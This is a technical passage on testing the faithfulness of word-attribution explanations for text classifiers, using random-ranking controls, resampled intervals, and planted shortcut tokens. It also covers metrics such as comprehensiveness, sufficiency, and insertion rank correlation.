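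The simplest control repeats the test with random scores in place of the attribution scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into the result. They keep the top 20% of tokens and calculate how much of the model's confidence survives:

retention = (f(kept tokens) − f(empty text)) / (f(full text) − f(empty text)).

They then do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the ranking beats. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a confidence of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the confidence to 0.72, so retention is 0.79. If this retention beats that of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

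A ranking can get a good raw score and still do worse than random rankings. Basu and Chakraborty also removed steps from the written reasoning of large language models. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was only 20%, because removing random steps did more damage. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 such configurations, and 49 of those passed on the raw score but failed on the win rate.

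Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient rankings of tokens on seven language models and four tasks. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates against random word sets were below 50%. Fourteen of those were for gradient rankings, which often put an opening word such as "a" at the top. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 worse than random, but three are within 1.5 points of 50%, and the win rate counts ties as losses. In a five-word text with one word kept, a fifth of the random sets contain the same word as the ranking, so a random ranking would win only about 40% of the time.

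A score that doesn't beat random rankings gives no support to the explanation. To find out whether the problem is the ranking or the test, the experimenter can score a ranking found by searching for the highest score. On Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa model, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.218, the gradient's ranking had 0.327, and the search reached 0.740. The test allowed much higher scores than the gradient's, so the problem was the gradient's ranking. If even the search barely beats random rankings, the experimenter can't use the test to judge any ranking on that model.

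A reversed ranking should score below a random one. When comprehensiveness covers every step, this control needs no extra runs, because the reversed ranking's comprehensiveness equals the original's sufficiency score. For LIME, the original scores 0.682 and the reverse 0.033, with random rankings in between. With ERASER's percentages, these two scores are no longer equal, so the experimenter has to run the reversed ranking separately. If the reversed ranking scores as well as the original, the score isn't measuring the order, and if it scores better, the code may have sorted the words in reverse.

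### Intervals, seeds and a second operator

A lead over random rankings can come from a few unusual texts. Basu and Chakraborty check this by resampling the texts 200 times and reporting the range that contains 95% of the resulting averages. For attention on e-SNLI with Llama 3.2, the win rate was 86.4%, with an interval from 82.1% to 90.7%. To compare two attribution methods, it is better to subtract their scores on each text and calculate an interval for the average difference, since both methods are scored on the same easy and hard texts. If that interval includes zero, the comparison doesn't show that either method is better.

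The number of random sets also limits what one text can show. Basu and Chakraborty's p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1).

A ranking that beats 46 of 50 sets has p = 5/51, or about 0.10, so a 92% win rate on a single text is weaker evidence than it looks.

An interval computed over texts describes only one trained classifier. To support a claim about an architecture, the experimenter has to train several copies with different seeds and compare the attribution methods within each copy. If the ranking of the methods changes from copy to copy, the claim about the architecture fails, but the result for one deployed classifier can still hold.

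The second operator in *ICE* fills the gaps with words from other texts. For the "gorgeous, witty" review, this lowers retention from 0.79 to 0.39 and the win rate from 92% to 68%. In five of 28 combinations of model and task, switching operators moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. The win rate for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while Qwen 2.5's was 77% under both operators. A user should not trust a ranking that beats random sets under one operator and loses to them under the other.

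The wording of a language model's prompt needs the same check. With three different prompts, GPT-2's gradient win rate on e-SNLI was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time with each prompt, no better than guessing among three labels.

### A score that random rankings win

The insertion rank correlation fails the random control outright. As the words return to an empty text, lowest-ranked first, it measures the rank correlation between the confidence and the step number. The table shows Zhou and Shah's results on film-review sentences:

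| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Insertion rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best score | 0.740 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.468 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.396 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.521 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.599 |

The two columns run in nearly opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.71.

A correct ranking puts words that oppose the label at the bottom, and the score penalizes it for doing so. Suppose a classifier adds up a fixed contribution from each word: 8 for "superb", 1 for "fun", −2 for "slow" and −4 for "dull". The total is 3, so the label is positive.

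| Ranking, highest first | Total as the words return | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| superb, fun, slow, dull (correct) | 0, −4, −6, −5, 3 | 0.10 |
| dull, slow, superb, fun | 0, 1, 9, 7, 3 | 0.60 |

The second ranking scores much better, even though it puts the two negative words at the top of an explanation for a positive label. Of the 24 possible orders, half score 0.60 and half, including the correct one, score 0.10. Random rankings therefore average 0.35, which is higher than the correct order's score.

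Leaving out words with negative attribution scores would not fix the measure. Zhou and Shah point out that an attribution method could lower all its scores until only one word's score was still positive. It would then get a perfect correlation as long as removing that word reduced the confidence.

A related measure from Chan and colleagues passes the control. It correlates the confidence with the attribution scores instead of the step numbers, and leaves out the empty text. For the totals in the example, it gives the correct ranking 0.87. If the wrong ranking assigns the same four scores to the wrong words, it gets −0.10. Both versions have been called "monotonicity", so a user has to check the formula.

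Chan and colleagues compared real and random rankings on six measures, including monotonicity, using 8,000 pairs per dataset and model. They define a measure's diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which the real ranking gets the better score.

| Measure | Real ranking preferred, BERT | Real ranking preferred, CNN | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
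| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Deletion correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Top-token flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which perform best and take little computation. The comparison assumes that real rankings are almost always more faithful than random ones, but the gradient results in *ICE* make that doubtful for some models. If a real ranking is no better than a random one, a measure could lose points for correctly scoring it low. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) avoids the assumption by editing models so that the faithful explanation is known, though it tests explanations written in sentences rather than word rankings.

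### Planting a word that decides the label

With ordinary text, nobody knows the correct ranking. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create texts for which they do know it:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as an invented token "#0" that always means label 0 and another, "#1", that always means label 1.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert a shortcut at random into each, and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the original data, which grows by 20%. Make a test set in which every text has a shortcut.
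3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier is almost 100% accurate on the shortcut test set and that the second is at chance level.
5. Rank the tokens for the first classifier with each attribution method.
6. Count how many of the planted tokens are at the top.

Step 4 is essential because missing a word that doesn't affect the classifier's output isn't a fault in the method. The classifiers trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on every shortcut test set, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The shortcut was therefore the only useful evidence about the label in those texts.

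Bastings and colleagues also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is in the text. In the other, both appear and whichever comes first determines the label. They inserted some of these tokens singly into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that no token was informative by itself. The table gives precision on SST-2, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks in the top one or two places.

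| Attribution method | BERT: single, context, order | LSTM: single, context, order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

Random rankings scored between 0.06 and 0.10 on the LSTM. The length of the gradient, the best method for BERT, found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts on the LSTM. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut precision on BERT by more than half, so two studies of "the gradient method" can reach opposite conclusions even if they differ only in this step.

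Precision also doesn't always show when a method ranks a planted word very low. On long IMDB reviews with the context shortcut, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT, but a reader would have to go through an average of 97 tokens in its ranking to find both planted ones, compared with two when tokens were ranked by the length of the gradient.

Planted words can also test the removal score, because the experimenter knows the correct ranking and can compare its score with those of random rankings. In the main test sets, the shortcut agrees with the review's original label about half the time. In those cases, deleting the shortcut leaves an ordinary review that the classifier labels the same way, so even a perfect ranking would flip only about half the labels overall. Bastings and colleagues also made test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, and the attribution methods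 performed much the same on them. These sets suit a removal test better, because deleting the shortcut should flip almost every label. If the correct ranking doesn't score clearly better than random rankings on these sets, the user shouldn't trust the removal score on that architecture.

### Planted sentences and function words

Zhou and Shah used the same approach to test the ranking they had built by searching for the highest removal score. They gave every review a random label, so the original words could not help predict it, and then planted evidence in three ways. A short addition is one word at the beginning or end, such as "terrible" or "excellent". A long addition is a sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" In the replacement condition, they changed common words and punctuation according to the label. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" for one label and "the" for the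 other, and punctuation became all periods or all commas. The replacements affected 27% of the words.

The symmetric version adds evidence to texts with either label, while the asymmetric version adds it only to texts with one label. The table gives the precision of several rankings.

| Ranking | Short, both versions | Long, symmetric | Long, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
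|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the best score | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98–1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.51–0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06–0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The search does best where removal produces a text like those in the other class. In the asymmetric long condition, only texts with one label have an added sentence, so deleting it produces a text like those with the other label. In the replacement condition, texts with one label have "the" where texts with the other have "a", so deleting "the" leaves neither word in that position. Zhou and Shah conclude that removal scores don't match this type of evidence. If a user suspects that a classifier relies on a choice between two words, swapping them is therefore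 a better test than deleting one.

The answer key may also be partly responsible for the low precision. It counts every word from the replacement sets as correct, but a classifier could do well using only the punctuation, since most sentences have some. A faithful ranking would then put one or two punctuation marks at the top and get a low precision. The same problem occurs with a planted sentence if the classifier uses just one of its words. High accuracy proves only that the classifier uses some of the planted evidence. Planting a single word removes this uncertainty.

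Attribution methods can't directly optimize these scores the way they can a removal score, because computing them requires knowing which words the experimenter planted. But the test is less realistic, since a planted token determines the label alone or with one other token, while a real review has many weak and overlapping cues. Success on one type of cue also doesn't guarantee success on another: for the LSTM on IMDB, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 on the single token and 0.35 on the token in context.

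The test also needs a newly trained classifier, so it can rule out a method for an architecture but can't prove that the method explains the deployed classifier correctly. Bastings and colleagues report results from one trained model and one run in each case, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance.

### When the scores disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that came first on one score often came last on another. More recent comparisons find groups of scores that agree. *DocXEval* covers models that read documents. In its results, AOPC, sufficiency and the scores that correlate attributions with changes in output ranked the methods similarly, but infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the others. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*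 (2024) reports a similar group for images, which includes scores computed by removing or inserting pixels step by step and scores based on correlation.

Agreement between measures computed from the same series of deletions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fault in the deletion operator would affect them equally. Comprehensiveness and the flip fraction are two such measures, and they put all seven of Zhou and Shah's rankings in the same order.

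Shanklin and colleagues argue that when scores disagree, it is usually because they test different claims, not because of measurement errors. They sort eight scores into three groups by the claim each one tests: that the attributions predict the size of changes in output, that removing the top features lowers the output, or that the top features are enough to support it. An explanation can be accurate on one claim and inaccurate on another, so the user has to decide which claim matters.

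This explanation is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, since the first tests whether words are necessary and the second whether they are sufficient, but it doesn't account for every disagreement. The insertion rank correlation gives random rankings the best score, which no sensible claim about a classifier would justify, so it is a bad measure. *DocXEval* also found no statistically significant differences between the attribution methods on infidelity or monotonicity, which suggests noise. It makes sense to apply the random control first and interpret disagreements only among the scores that pass.

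### Classifiers with nothing to find

A removal test can't rank explanations of a classifier that has learned nothing. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial 20-token texts. One dataset consisted of periods and commas in random order, and another of shuffled punctuation marks. The labels were random, so the models performed at chance level.

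The researchers recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first, across ten training seeds. With no signal in the data, the top token should fall equally often at every position. They measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT on the shuffled punctuation, the plain gradient scored 0.44 and the other methods scored between 0.23 and 0.31. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on this dataset, with an average of 0.06 compared with 0.30, but a stronger preference for particular punctuation marks (0.29 compared with 0.19).

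Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not distinguish the gradient from the other methods. Every score was between −0.07 and 0.01, and the gradient's were all 0.00. The paper's prose swaps the two definitions, describing sufficiency as removing the top token and comprehensiveness as removing everything else, but its equations are the standard ones, in which sufficiency compares the full text with the top token alone. Here, a zero on either measure means only that the probability didn't change on average, although zero normally counts as excellent for sufficiency and useless for comprehensiveness.

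Even that may follow from the random labels. According to the paper, the scores track the probability of the correct label. If a coin flip decides which of two labels is correct, that probability averages one half for any text, before and after removal. So the scores for any ranking that doesn't depend on the label must average zero, whatever the model has learned. Tracking the probability of the predicted label instead would make this a fairer test of the two scores.

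Kamp and colleagues conclude that the scores can't be used to detect biased explanations of models that failed to learn their task, and suggest treating near-zero scores as a warning about the model. Random rankings would also score about zero for such a model, so the random control would also reveal the problem.

Position bias needs a separate check that counts where the top-ranked words fall across many texts. This takes no extra runs if the rankings already exist. Important words may appear in regular places in a real task, so Kamp and colleagues controlled for this by joining three sentences from a causal-relations dataset in all six possible orders. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98 on this task. BERT's top-ranked words still fell slightly more often in the last sentence, although each sentence appeared in every position equally often.
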